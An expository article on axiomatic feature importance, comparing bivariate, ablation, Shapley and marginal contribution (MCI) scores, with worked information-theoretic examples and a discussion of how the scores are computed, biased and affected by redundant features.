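# Marginal contribution, elimination and redundancy axioms for feature importance, and which of them can hold together

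## How predictive power is turned into importance scores

Feature importance methods in statistics and machine learning measure how much each input variable, or feature, matters when predicting an outcome. In a medical data set, the features might be age, blood pressure and the activity of several thousand genes, and the outcome might be a diagnosis. An importance score is a rule that gives each feature a number. Scientists use these numbers to choose which genes to study in the laboratory, and engineers use them to check what a model relies on.

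Many such rules exist, and they give different results. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, imagine a data scientist who trains a model to predict daily bicycle rentals from 12 features. She scores the features once by shuffling each feature's values and once by retraining the model without the feature. Both top-six lists include temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since data collection began, but in different orders. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and she has no obvious way to tell which one she wanted.

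One response is to write down axioms that any sensible score should satisfy, then work out which scores satisfy them and whether all the axioms can hold together. Game theorists have used this approach since the 1950s to study how to divide the proceeds of joint work, and one of the best-known importance scores comes from that research.

### Valuing sets of features

Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach (2022) point out in *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* that most scores that work with any kind of model are computed in two steps. Let F be the set of all available features and Y the outcome. First, the analyst gives every subset S of F a value ν(S), which measures how well Y can be predicted from the features in S alone. Second, a scoring rule turns these values into one number per feature. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, so the rule has to reduce 1,024 values to ten numbers,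 and there is more than one reasonable way to do this.

The choice of the value function ν matters as much as the choice of scoring rule. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, sort 26 explanation methods by how they remove features, what they measure about the model afterwards, and how they summarise the result for each feature. The first two choices determine ν, and the third is the scoring rule. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, judge that the value function is often the most consequential modelling choice when the Shapley value (defined below) is used to explain single predictions.

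The usual definition of ν starts from a loss function ℓ, which assigns a penalty to each prediction according to how far it misses:

$$\nu(S) = \min_{\hat y}\, \mathbb{E}[\ell(\hat y, Y)] \;-\; \min_{g \in G(S)} \mathbb{E}[\ell(g(X), Y)]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over the population, X is the values of the features, and G(S) is the set of predictors that use only the features in S. The left-hand term is the loss of the best constant guess and the right-hand term is the loss of the best predictor with access to S, so ν(S) is how much access to S reduces the loss. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call this quantity universal predictive power. With no features, the best predictor is the best constant, so ν(∅) = 0.

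Adding features can never lower ν. If T contains S, a prediction rule for T can ignore the features outside S, so the best rule for T does at least as well as the best rule for S, and ν(S) ≤ ν(T). This argument applies to ideal predictors, but a model trained on limited data can get worse when it receives an extra column of noise, so an estimate of ν can fall. Catav, Fu and colleagues (2021) prove in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* that estimates of ν are still almost monotone, and that this is enough to approximate the score they propose.

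Two choices of loss give ν a familiar meaning. With squared error, the best constant guess is the mean of Y, and its loss is the variance of Y. The best predictor from S is the average of Y given S, and its loss is the variance that remains once S is known. The difference is the explained variance:

$$\nu(S) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid S)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S])$$

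The other choice leads to information theory. The entropy of Y, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a certain outcome has 0, and a yes/no outcome with probability 1/4 of yes has about 0.81. The conditional entropy H(Y | S) is the average entropy of Y that remains after one learns the values of the features in S. The mutual information I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S) is the average number of bits of uncertainty about Y that S removes.

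Suppose the predictor outputs a probability for each possible outcome, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Covert and colleagues show that the average loss is then H(Y | S) plus a term for the gap between the predicted and true probabilities. This term is never negative, and it is zero when the predicted probabilities are correct. The lowest possible average loss is therefore H(Y | S) with the features in S and H(Y) without any features, so ν(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S) = I(Y; S).

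Under this definition, the gain from adding a feature f to S is the information f provides about Y when S is already known. Under squared error, the gain is an average of variances. Neither quantity can be negative, so in both cases adding a feature never lowers ν.

### Explaining a model and explaining the data

The definition of ν leaves open which predictors belong in G(S), and explaining a trained model calls for a different choice than explaining the quantity it predicts. Catav and colleagues give the example of a scientist who wants to know what determines workers' salaries. Her features are age, education, experience, gender and each worker's last salary. The last salary already reflects most of what the other features contribute, so a trained model may rely on it almost alone. A score meant to explain that model should give nearly all the importance to last salary. But the scientist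 wants to explain salaries themselves, and education still contributes to them even though the last salary already reflects it.

To explain a model, the analyst keeps the trained model fixed and measures how well it performs without the features outside S, for instance by averaging its output over their possible values. To explain the data, she lets G(S) contain any predictor based on S, which in practice requires training a new model for each subset. The value of education alone is then how well anyone could predict the outcome from education alone, whether or not the full model used it. Covert and colleagues show that the two calculations agree for an optimal model under squared error or logarithmic loss, provided the averaging accounts for how the missing features depend on the known ones.

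Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on who is asking. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what the bank's own model did. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response does not care which of several equally accurate models was used. For both cases, Chen and colleagues compared a model-faithful attribution with one that respects correlations in the data, each applied to single predictions. On real loan data, simulated applicants cut their predicted risk of default much further when they changed the features that the model-faithful attribution ranked highest. When a drug response was simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients, the attribution that respects correlations recovered more of the 40.

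Explaining the data still requires models, because nobody has the best possible predictor. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three targets of explanation: a fitted model, a learning algorithm, and the process that generated the data. They note that to explain the data-generating process, an analyst has to use a strong learner in place of the ideal predictor, so the work resembles an analysis of the learning algorithm but takes more computation. They also warn that a high score does not imply that the feature causes the outcome. Catav and colleagues wrote their axioms for explaining data, and ν below always means the best possible prediction from S.

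### Scoring single features

The simplest score for a feature f is the bivariate score ν({f}), the predictive power of f alone. Geneticists use scores of this kind when they scan a genome for variants associated with a disease. The ablation score is ν(F) − ν(F without f), the loss in predictive power when only f is removed from the full set. Statisticians also call it leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO.

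Ewald and colleagues give the example of a doctor with a panel of biomarkers. She could use the bivariate score to find which biomarkers have any association with the disease, but she would need the ablation score to decide whether she can skip a blood test when she already has all the other results.

Bivariate and ablation scores can each miss predictive information that the other detects. Let Y be the exclusive-or (XOR) of two independent fair bits, so that Y is 1 exactly when the bits differ. Either bit alone gives no information about Y, so both bivariate scores are zero. Together the bits determine Y, and each has an ablation score of 1 bit. Now let Y equal a feature X₁, and let X₂ be X₁ plus a little noise. X₂ alone predicts Y very well, but its ablation score is zero because it adds no information about Y once X₁ is known.

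The Shapley value uses all the subsets. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players form coalitions and v(S) is the amount that coalition S can win. In a later account, Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Line the players up in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and record how much each one adds to the players already in line. A player's value is the average of that amount. With features as players and n features in total, the Shapley value of f is

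$$\phi(f) = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{f\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[\nu(S \cup \{f\}) - \nu(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before f.

In one of Shapley's own examples, each player holds either a left or a right glove. A pair is worth one dollar, and a single glove is worth nothing. With one player of each kind, the Shapley value gives each player $0.50. If a second player with a right glove joins, the owner of the left glove gets about $0.67 and the other two get about $0.17 each. This split is sensible for a market, since right gloves are now in oversupply. Much of the dispute over importance scores is about whether it is also sensible for two features that carry the same information.

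Four axioms single out the Shapley value:

- Efficiency: the scores of all features sum to ν(F).
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set of the others get the same score.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set of the others gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score under it is the sum of its scores under those two.

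The proof that no other rule satisfies all four axioms starts with a value function that equals a positive number c when S contains every feature in a set T, and 0 otherwise. Features outside T never add anything, so by the dummy axiom they get zero. Features inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by efficiency those scores sum to c, so each is c divided by the size of T. Every value function with ν(∅) = 0 is a sum of functions of this kind minus another such sum. Moving the subtracted functions to the other side of the equation and applying additivity to both sides leaves only one possible set of scores for ν.

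According to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley needed only three axioms because he stated efficiency in a stronger form that also covers dummy players. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that it is enough to apply the axioms to a single game, the smaller games that arise when some of its players are absent, and the sums and differences of these. This weakens the objection that additivity, unlike the other axioms, links one prediction problem to others that may interest nobody.

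### An example in bits

Catav and colleagues use a small example that is easy to work through by hand. Take three independent fair bits f1, f2 and f3, and let Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3). Y is 1 when f1 is 1 and at least one of f2 and f3 is 1, which happens with probability 3/8. The entropy of Y is therefore about 0.954 bits. With mutual information as ν, the values of all the subsets are:

| Known features | Bits of uncertainty left | ν |
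|---|---|---|
| none | 0.954 | 0 |
| f1 | 0.406 | 0.549 |
| f2 alone, or f3 alone | 0.906 | 0.049 |
| f1 with f2, or f1 with f3 | 0.250 | 0.704 |
| f2 with f3 | 0.750 | 0.204 |
| all three | 0 | 0.954 |

The row for f1 averages two equally likely cases. If f1 is 0, Y is certainly 0, so 0 bits of uncertainty remain. If f1 is 1, Y is 1 with probability 3/4, which leaves 0.811 bits. The average is 0.406. When only f2 is known, there are again two equally likely cases. If f2 is 1, Y equals f1 and one bit remains. If f2 is 0, Y is 1 with probability 1/4 and 0.811 bits remain. The average is 0.906. When f1 and f2 are both known, Y is uncertain only if f1 = 1 and f2 = 0. This happens a quarter of the time and leaves one bit, so the average is 0.250. When f2 and f3 are known, Y depends on f1 in three cases out of four, leaving one bit each time, so the average is 0.750.

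A feature's bivariate score is its value on its own, which is 0.549 for f1 and 0.049 for each of the others. A feature's ablation score is the value of the full set, 0.954, minus the value of the set without that feature. This is 0.954 − 0.204 = 0.75 for f1 and 0.954 − 0.704 = 0.25 for each of f2 and f3.

A feature's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over the six possible orders. In two orders f1 comes first and adds 0.549. In two it comes second, after f2 or f3, and adds 0.704 − 0.049 = 0.656 (calculated from unrounded values). In the other two it comes last and adds 0.75. Its average is 0.65. The feature f2 adds 0.049 when it comes first, 0.156 when it comes second and 0.25 when it comes last. The second-place figure happens to be the same whether f1 or f3 comes before it. The average for f2 is 0.15, and the same holds for f3.

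| Score | f1 | f2 | f3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bivariate | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Ablation | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Shapley | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

All three rules rank f1 first, but they score f2 very differently. Its ablation score is five times its bivariate score because the features complement each other, so f2 adds more predictive power when f1 is already known. Only the Shapley values sum to ν(F), as the efficiency axiom requires.

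The choice of loss matters little here. The feature f1 receives 69% of the Shapley total when ν is explained variance and 68% when ν is measured in bits. Copying a feature matters far more. Catav and colleagues chose this example because the Shapley value of f1 falls sharply once the data contain copies of f1.

### Four axioms for explaining data

Shapley's axioms describe a fair division of a payoff. Catav and colleagues, and later Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2022) in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, instead based their axioms on how a scientist should expect a score to behave when her data set gains or loses columns.

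The marginal contribution axiom requires a feature's importance score to be at least its ablation score, which is how much worse predictions get when only that feature is missing.

Under the elimination axiom, removing features from the data can lower the scores of the remaining features or leave them unchanged, but cannot raise them. Equivalently, adding features can never make an existing one less important. Catav and colleagues derive their score, MCI, from the marginal contribution and elimination axioms, together with a requirement that scores be as small as those two axioms allow.

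Invariance under redundancy requires that adding a redundant feature leave every existing score unchanged. A feature is redundant if one can compute it from the features already present, as one can compute body mass index from height and weight. Such a feature adds no information about Y beyond what the others hold. Duplication invariance makes the same requirement only for exact copies.

Symmetry under duplication requires a feature and its copy, such as height in centimetres and height in inches, to receive the same score. The axiom does not fix how high that score should be, so both copies can score zero or both can score highly.

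## The marginal contribution and elimination axioms, and the score they determine

Both axioms concern missing features, so Catav and colleagues first define elimination. Eliminating a set T from F leaves a smaller feature set, each subset of which keeps its value under ν. In the table of values for Y = f1 AND (f2 OR f3), eliminating f3 deletes the rows that contain f3 and changes no other number.

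Let Imp_F(f) be the score of f when the available features are F. The marginal contribution axiom requires, for every f in F,

$$\mathrm{Imp}_F(f) \;\ge\; \nu(F) - \nu(F \setminus \{f\})$$

and the elimination axiom requires, for every set T of features other than f,

$$\mathrm{Imp}_{F \setminus T}(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{Imp}_F(f)$$

The right-hand side of the first formula is the ablation score, which measures how much worse predictions get when f is removed and every other feature is kept. Any loss means f supplies something the others cannot, so Catav and colleagues require f's importance score to be at least that large. The importance score may be larger, because a feature with a close substitute has an ablation score near zero however well it predicts Y.

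They give two reasons for elimination. First, a feature may be useful only in combination with others, so removing those others can hide its importance. Second, a feature with high predictive power given the present features does not lose that power when the scientist measures a new one. The ranking of the features can still change, since a new feature may raise some scores more than others.

### XOR with and without a copy

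When Y = f1 XOR f2 for two independent fair bits, each feature has a bivariate score of 0 and an ablation score of 1 bit. The bivariate score therefore violates the marginal contribution axiom. It satisfies elimination, since ν({f}) does not depend on which other features are present.

If we now add a third column g that is an exact copy of f1, removing f1 loses no information about Y, because g and f2 still determine it. The ablation score of f1 therefore falls from 1 bit to 0. Removing g would raise the score again, so the ablation score violates elimination, which the bivariate score satisfies. The ablation score does satisfy the marginal contribution axiom, by definition.

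Without g, the ablation score of f1 is 1 bit, so by the marginal contribution axiom f1 must score at least 1 bit. By the elimination axiom, adding g cannot lower that score. So f1 must still score at least 1 bit with all three columns present, even though its bivariate and ablation scores are then both 0. Its Shapley value is also too low, at about 0.17 bits, because the values in this example match those of Shapley's glove game, with f2 as the only left glove.

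### The theorem

The same argument works for any feature set. Take a feature f and any set S of other features.

1. Eliminate every feature outside S except f. The remaining features are S and f, and all their subsets keep their values.
2. Apply the marginal contribution axiom to what remains. The ablation score of f is now ν(S ∪ {f}) − ν(S), so f scores at least this much.
3. Put the eliminated features back. By the elimination axiom the score of f does not fall, so with the full set F it is still at least ν(S ∪ {f}) − ν(S).

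This holds for every choice of S, so the score of f is at least the largest of these gains:

$$\mathrm{Imp}_F(f) \;\ge\; \max_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{f\}} \bigl[\nu(S \cup \{f\}) - \nu(S)\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the MCI of f. In their preprint, Catav and colleagues prove the bound by induction, removing one feature at a time.

MCI satisfies both axioms. The set of all other features is one candidate for S, and the gain there is the ablation score, so the maximum is at least that score. Eliminating features removes some candidates for S and leaves the gains at the others unchanged, so the maximum cannot increase. So MCI is a valid score, and no valid score is lower for any feature.

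The proof doesn't assume that ν is monotone, so the result also covers tables of estimated values, in which an extra feature sometimes makes predictions worse. Monotonicity only ensures that MCI is never negative.

### What minimalism adds

Many scores satisfy the first two axioms. One is twice the MCI. Another gives every feature the same value, ν(F), so it provides no information about any particular feature. This constant score satisfies the marginal contribution axiom because no ablation score exceeds ν(F), and the elimination axiom because removing features cannot raise ν(F).

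Catav and colleagues therefore add a third axiom, minimalism, which requires each feature's score to be no higher than its score under any other rule that satisfies the first two axioms. By the theorem, MCI is the only score that satisfies all three.

They justify minimalism by pointing out that multiplying MCI by any number greater than one gives a score that also satisfies the first two axioms. Janssen and colleagues likewise describe minimalism as a way to exclude trivial variations. But it also excludes rules that are not just rescaled versions of MCI, such as one that adds up a feature's gains over all sets of the other features instead of taking the largest gain. This sum satisfies the marginal contribution axiom because the ablation score is one of its terms and no term is negative, and it satisfies elimination because removing features only removes terms.

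This rule can rank features differently from MCI. Let f1, f2 and f3 be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, let Y = f1·f2 + 0.8·f3, and let ν be explained variance. The feature f1 adds 1 when f2 is present and nothing otherwise, while f3 always adds 0.64. MCI therefore ranks f1 above f3, with scores of 1 and 0.64. Summing the gains over the four subsets of the other two features gives 2 for f1 and 2.56 for f3, which reverses the order.

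Minimalism is thus why MCI uses a maximum. The case for it is weaker than for the other two axioms, because it only selects the most cautious rule among those that satisfy them and does not describe how importance should behave when data change. Janssen and colleagues leave it out of their axioms because they do not make uniqueness a priority. Even without minimalism, anyone who accepts marginal contribution and elimination has to accept MCI as a lower limit.

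### Properties of MCI

In the AND-OR example, each feature has four possible contexts, meaning sets of other features to which it can be added. The gains in bits are:

| Feature | Added to nothing | Added to one other feature | Added to both others | MCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.549 | 0.656 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| f2 | 0.049 | 0.156 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| f3 | 0.049 | 0.156 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The MCI scores sum to 1.25, which is more than ν(F) = 0.954. Catav and colleagues prove that the sum can never be less than ν(F). If the analyst adds the features one at a time, the gains sum to ν(F), and each gain is at most the MCI of the feature added. The same argument shows that, for any subset S, ν(S) is never more than the total MCI of the features in S. MCI scores are therefore not shares of a total, and dividing them by their sum would give percentages with no clear meaning.

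MCI is also never lower than the bivariate, ablation or Shapley score. The bivariate score is the gain when f is added to the empty set, and the ablation score is the gain when f is added to all the other features. The Shapley value is a weighted average of all the gains, so it cannot exceed the largest gain, which is MCI.

MCI satisfies two of Shapley's axioms in their original form. It satisfies the dummy axiom because a feature that adds nothing to any set has a maximum gain of zero. It satisfies symmetry because features that add the same amount to every set have the same maximum gain. Catav and colleagues prove a stronger form of symmetry, in which f2 scores at least as high as f1 if replacing f1 with f2 never lowers the value of a set. They also show that adding an exact copy of a feature leaves the existing scores unchanged.

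Additivity holds for MCI only as an inequality. If a value function is the sum of two others, a feature's MCI under the sum is at most the total of its MCIs under the two. Suppose f1 adds 1 to the first function only when f2 is present, and adds 1 to the second only when f2 is absent. Its MCI is 1 under each function. Under their sum, f1 adds 1 whether or not f2 is present, so its MCI is still 1, while the two separate MCIs total 2.

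Game theorists used the maximum gain as an upper limit long before anyone used it to score features. According to a review of *Remarks on the reasonable set of outcomes in a general coalition function*, Milnor proposed in 1952 that a player can reasonably receive at most their largest marginal contribution. This makes sense when players divide a fixed sum of money, since nobody should be paid more than they could ever add. The marginal contribution and elimination axioms instead make this quantity the least that a feature can receive.

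Young's marginality axiom, also from game theory, differs from the marginal contribution axiom despite the similar name. It requires a player's payoff to depend only on how much that player adds to each coalition. The bivariate, ablation, Shapley and MCI scores all satisfy it, since each is calculated from a feature's own gains. The Shapley value is the only one that satisfies Young's axiom together with symmetry and efficiency. Young's axiom sets no minimum payoff, but the marginal contribution axiom does, and the bivariate and Shapley scores can both fall below it. The rule that gives every feature ν(F) satisfies the marginal contribution axiom but violates Young's, because a feature's score can rise when only other features become more useful.

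### When MCI equals a simpler score

MCI equals the bivariate score when the value function is submodular, meaning that a feature's gain never grows as other features join. Each feature's largest gain is then the one it makes alone. This happens, for example, when features are separate noisy measurements of the same thing. Let Y be a fair bit, and let f1 and f2 each report Y with an independent 10% chance of error. Either report alone provides 0.53 bits, but the second adds only 0.21 bits because it mostly repeats the first. Both features therefore have an MCI of 0.53 and an ablation score of 0.21.

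Cheng, Balasubramaniam and colleagues extend this result to cases where it holds only approximately in *Greedy Modality Selection via Approximate Submodular Maximization* (2022). They study blocks of inputs, such as patches of an image or individual traffic sensors. Suppose that once Y is known, no set of blocks provides more than ε bits about any other set. Then the MCI of a block is at least its bivariate score and at most ε higher, so the analyst can replace an exponential search with one model per block.

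To check the assumption, Cheng and colleagues estimated the average mutual information between blocks. It fell from 2.19 to 0.08 for images of handwritten digits once the digit was known, and from 0.63 to 0.22 for traffic sensors once the day of the week was known. These averages are encouraging, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest dependence between any two sets. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the assumption is quite restrictive for single features, rather than blocks of different kinds of data.

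A feature's MCI equals its ablation score when the gain from adding it never shrinks as the set of other features grows. Janssen and colleagues prove that this condition holds for a feature f when gains are measured by mutual information and f is independent of all the other features taken together. If f is independent of a set S, the information f provides about Y once S is known equals the information f provides about Y and S jointly. Enlarging S can only increase this joint information, so the gain is largest when f is added to all the other features. The three bits in the AND-OR example are independent, which is why their MCI and ablation scores agree.

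With the copied XOR bit, the best context for f1 lies between these extremes. f1 adds nothing when it is alone or when both g and f2 are present, but it adds 1 bit to f2. Real data often contain both complements and substitutes, and in such data MCI can find importance that both simpler scores miss. A scientist can also learn from the best context itself, which here shows that f1 matters in combination with f2.

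### Should a new feature ever lower a score?

Under the elimination axiom, adding a feature to the data can raise another feature's score but never lower it. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts reading ability because older children have bigger feet and read better. Once age is in the data, shoe size adds almost nothing to the prediction. Many scientists would conclude that shoe size had looked important only because they had not measured age. The axiom still requires shoe size to score at least as high as it did before age was added.

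Catav and colleagues can reply that shoe size still carries as much information about reading as before, and that someone who doesn't know the children's ages could still use it. This is correct, and it shows that the disagreement is about what importance should measure. Learning about age gives no reason to lower the score if importance measures how much a feature can tell us about the outcome. But if it measures what a feature tells us beyond everything else we know, the score should fall, and elimination is the wrong axiom.

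Elimination also makes scores depend on which features the scientist measured. Catav and colleagues object that under the Shapley value, measuring more proteins from one biological pathway can make each protein look less important. Under MCI, measuring more features can raise an existing feature's score but never lower it, because each new feature doubles the number of contexts in which the existing one might show a large gain. A feature's MCI in one data set is therefore a lower bound on its MCI when more features are added, and comparing scores from two studies that measured different features can mislead even if both scores are exact.

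A separate objection to the marginal contribution axiom comes from a case that Harel and colleagues describe, in which earaches have nothing to do with cancer but help to predict it once the researcher knows who chews gum. The axiom requires earaches to have a positive score in this case. Janssen and colleagues therefore drop marginal contribution but keep elimination.

### Is the best case the right summary?

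Harel and colleagues explain that taking the maximum keeps a score from missing meaningful information, whatever correlated features are present. This is a good reason for a biologist choosing which genes to test in the laboratory to use the maximum. She would want to know about a gene that is very informative in some context, even if it adds nothing in most others.

The drawback is that MCI does not reflect how many contexts a feature is useful in. Suppose Y is the parity of ten independent fair bits, meaning that Y is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Any nine of the bits give no information about Y, but all ten determine it. Each bit therefore gets an MCI of 1, although it adds information in only one of its 512 contexts, the one that contains the other nine bits. A feature that equals a fair bit Y also gets an MCI of 1, but it determines Y without any other features. A doctor who could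 order only one test would want the second kind of feature, and MCI does not distinguish it from the first.

MCI is also a poor guide to choosing a small set of features. Several features can score highly because of the same information, and Catav and colleagues themselves advise against using such a score for selection. Cheng and colleagues found that the central patches of an image ranked highest by MCI. A greedy search, which at each step added the patch with the largest gain given those already chosen, picked patches from different parts of the image. With 49 patches to choose from, the greedy selections gave slightly lower prediction error than the MCI ranking for sets of fewer than 15 patches.

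The best-case gain can even be too low. Let A, B and C be independent fair bits. Suppose f1 consists of A and B, f2 consists of B and C, and the outcome Y consists of the two bits B and (A XOR C). Alone, f1 provides B, a gain of 1 bit. When f2 is already present, B is known and f1 provides A XOR C instead, again a gain of 1 bit. So the MCI of f1 is 1, the same as if f1 contained only A or only B, because no single context includes both gains.

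Janssen and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated data. They built an outcome from four features in two correlated pairs, and gave only the first pair an additional joint effect on the outcome. MCI scored all four about equally. Including a feature's partner in the context reveals their joint effect but hides the information they share. Marginal contribution and elimination would allow a higher score for the first pair, since they only set a minimum, but minimalism rules it out.

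### Computing the maximum

Calculating MCI exactly requires the value of every subset of F, and each value requires training at least one model. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and with 50 there are about 10¹⁵. In a timing test on data from 571 patients, Janssen and colleagues could process only 19 features in an hour. The Shapley value requires the same subset values, and Catav and colleagues see no reason to expect MCI to be easier to compute.

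They describe two exact shortcuts. The first applies when only interactions among a few features matter, as may be true of genes. If gains stop growing once a context contains more than k features, the analyst can ignore larger contexts. With 50 features and k = 2, she needs 20,876 models to get the values of all sets of up to three features. Under this assumption, Janssen and colleagues could process 130 features in an hour. The assumption fails in the parity example, where contexts of up to two features would give every bit a score of zero.

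The second shortcut lets the analyst stop early. Suppose she has checked every context of up to three features, and every set of three achieves at least 90% of ν(F). Any larger context contains one of these sets, so f cannot add more than 10% of ν(F) to it. If she has found a context where f adds that much, she has found the maximum. This works best when a few features are enough for good predictions, and it saves little computation in a problem like XOR.

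Otherwise she can sample random orders of the features and record how much f adds to the features before it in each order. The average of these gains estimates the Shapley value and the largest estimates MCI, so she can use the same trained models for both. If the values of ν are exact, the largest sampled gain is never above MCI, but it can be below it if she hasn't drawn a set of features to which f adds the most.

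How often this happens depends on the data. For their tests on 50 genes, Catav and colleagues drew 2¹⁵ = 32,768 orders. Suppose f achieves its full gain whenever two particular partners come before it. They do in a third of all orders, so sampling finds the full gain within a few orders. But if the other features include substitutes for f, the full gain may appear only when the two partners are the only features before it. Each order has a 1 in 58,800 chance of placing them that way, so a sample of 32,768 orders would probably miss the full gain.

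### Noise pushes the maximum up

In practice, analysts estimate the values of ν from finite data, and errors in these estimates bias the maximum upwards. Suppose f is pure noise, so its true gain is zero in every context, and an analyst estimates its gain in 1,000 contexts with independent, normally distributed errors. The average estimate will be close to zero, but the largest will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above zero. Errors from a single data set are usually correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

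*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) questions whether the Shapley value should rely on all subsets of features, since many of them may be poorly estimated. The concern is more serious for MCI, where one bad estimate can determine a feature's score. Janssen and colleagues shuffled the values of 40 genes among patients, which removes any real relation to the disease, and MCI still gave each gene a non-zero median score.

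With enough data the problem disappears. Catav and colleagues prove a guarantee for predictors that name a class and incur a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. With probability at least 1 − δ, all estimated MCI scores are within ε of their true values if the number of samples m satisfies

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(d + |F| + \log_2\frac{2}{\delta}\right)$$

where |F| is the number of features and d is the base-2 logarithm of the largest number of candidate predictors for any subset. The number of features enters only linearly, although the number of contexts grows exponentially. Even so, for 50 features, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula asks for more than 11,000 samples before counting d. The breast cancer data set that both groups used has 571 patients. The formula gives a sufficient number, and fewer samples may do, but it offers no assurance for a data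 set of that size.

An analyst with limited data can reduce the bias by splitting the sample, using one part to find the best context for each feature and the other to measure the gain in that context. The errors that made a context look good in the first part then do not inflate the final estimate. If she picks the wrong context, the score will tend to be too low instead of too high.

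## Duplicates and redundant features: invariance and symmetry

Many data sets contain columns that repeat information from other columns. Adding such a column must not lower any existing score under the elimination axiom, or raise one under the invariance axioms.

### Three demands

Let F be the original feature set, and let F′ be F with one more feature g. Both invariance axioms require that

$$\mathrm{Imp}_{F'}(f) = \mathrm{Imp}_F(f) \quad \text{for every } f \text{ in } F,$$

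duplication invariance only when g is a copy of a feature in F, and redundancy invariance whenever one can compute g from the features in F taken together. Duplication symmetry instead requires g and the feature it copies to have equal scores in F′.

Catav and colleagues introduced duplication invariance as a property of MCI and proved it rather than assuming it. Janssen and colleagues combine redundancy invariance and duplication symmetry into a single axiom. They trace both parts to *Classification with Correlated Features*, a 2011 paper by Toloşi and Lengauer, who called the corresponding properties group size invariance and the correlated group property.

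Trained models show why someone might want these axioms. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, may use two copies of a feature equally often and split the importance between them, which lowers the original's score. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, may keep one copy and drop the other, so the two get different scores. Janssen and colleagues argue that the original is still as closely related to the outcome as it was before the copy was added, so a score that explains the data should stay the same.

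Toloşi and Lengauer wanted symmetry because a feature that adds nothing to the best prediction may still belong to the true causal model, and so should not be scored as unimportant. Symmetry alone does not prevent this, since two copies can both score zero, as they do under the ablation score. If invariance also holds, the original keeps the score it had before the copy was added and symmetry gives the copy the same score, which is a good reason to require both.

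### What counts as a copy

For Janssen and colleagues, g is a copy of f if a one-to-one function converts f into g, so that one can also recover f from g. The logarithm of a gene count is a copy of the count in this sense. Catav and colleagues define copies by their predictive value instead. They call f and g duplicates if, for every set S of other features,

$$\nu(S \cup \{f\}) = \nu(S \cup \{g\}) = \nu(S \cup \{f, g\}).$$

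This definition also covers features that are not exact copies. Suppose two clinics each record whether a patient smokes, and each adds its own random case number to the entry. Neither entry determines the other, but they are interchangeable for predicting lung disease. For a score calculated from ν alone, the difference between the definitions does not matter, because ν has the same values as it would with an exact copy. Any such score that satisfies redundancy invariance therefore satisfies duplication invariance under both definitions.

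A redundant feature is different from a useless one. Whether g is redundant depends only on the other features, not on the outcome. A column of fresh random numbers is useless for predicting Y, but it is not a function of the other columns, so redundancy invariance does not apply to it.

Catav and colleagues give an example between these cases. Y equals X₁, which has variance 1, and every other column is a noisy version of X₁ with a correlation of 0.5 to it. Once X₁ is known, the other columns cannot improve the prediction, but none of them is redundant because each contains its own noise. With explained variance as ν, MCI gives 1 to X₁ and 0.25 to each noisy version. These scores stay the same however many noisy versions there are, even though neither invariance axiom requires it.

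### Only the total information matters

Redundancy invariance is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose that two feature sets F and G both contain f, and that one can compute every feature in either set from the features in the other. If an analyst starts with F and adds the features of G one at a time, each addition is redundant, so the score of f never changes. The same holds if she starts with G and adds the features of F. Both routes end at the union of the two sets, so

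$$\mathrm{Imp}_F(f) = \mathrm{Imp}_{F \cup G}(f) = \mathrm{Imp}_G(f).$$

A redundancy-invariant score can therefore depend only on f and the total information in F, not on how the analyst divided that information into columns.

Height and weight together contain the same information as height and body mass index (BMI), since BMI is weight divided by height squared. Suppose that the risk of a disease depends only on BMI and, for simplicity, that BMI is independent of height. Height is then useless for predicting the risk in a data set with BMI and height, but valuable in one with weight and height, where it is needed to calculate BMI. A redundancy-invariant score must still give height the same number in both data sets.

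Two very different rules can do this. The bivariate score uses only f, and the rule that gives every feature ν(F) uses only the total information.

### When symmetry follows from invariance

Let g be a copy of f, and let F* be the set F with f replaced by g.

1. Adding g to F leaves the score of f unchanged.
2. Adding f to F* leaves the score of g unchanged.
3. Both additions produce the same enlarged set. In that set, f has the score it had in F, and g has the score it had in F*.
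4. F and F* differ only in how one column writes down its values. If the score ignores such relabelling, f and g have equal scores.

Redundancy invariance therefore implies duplication symmetry for any score that ignores relabelling. Since both added features are copies, duplication invariance is already enough.

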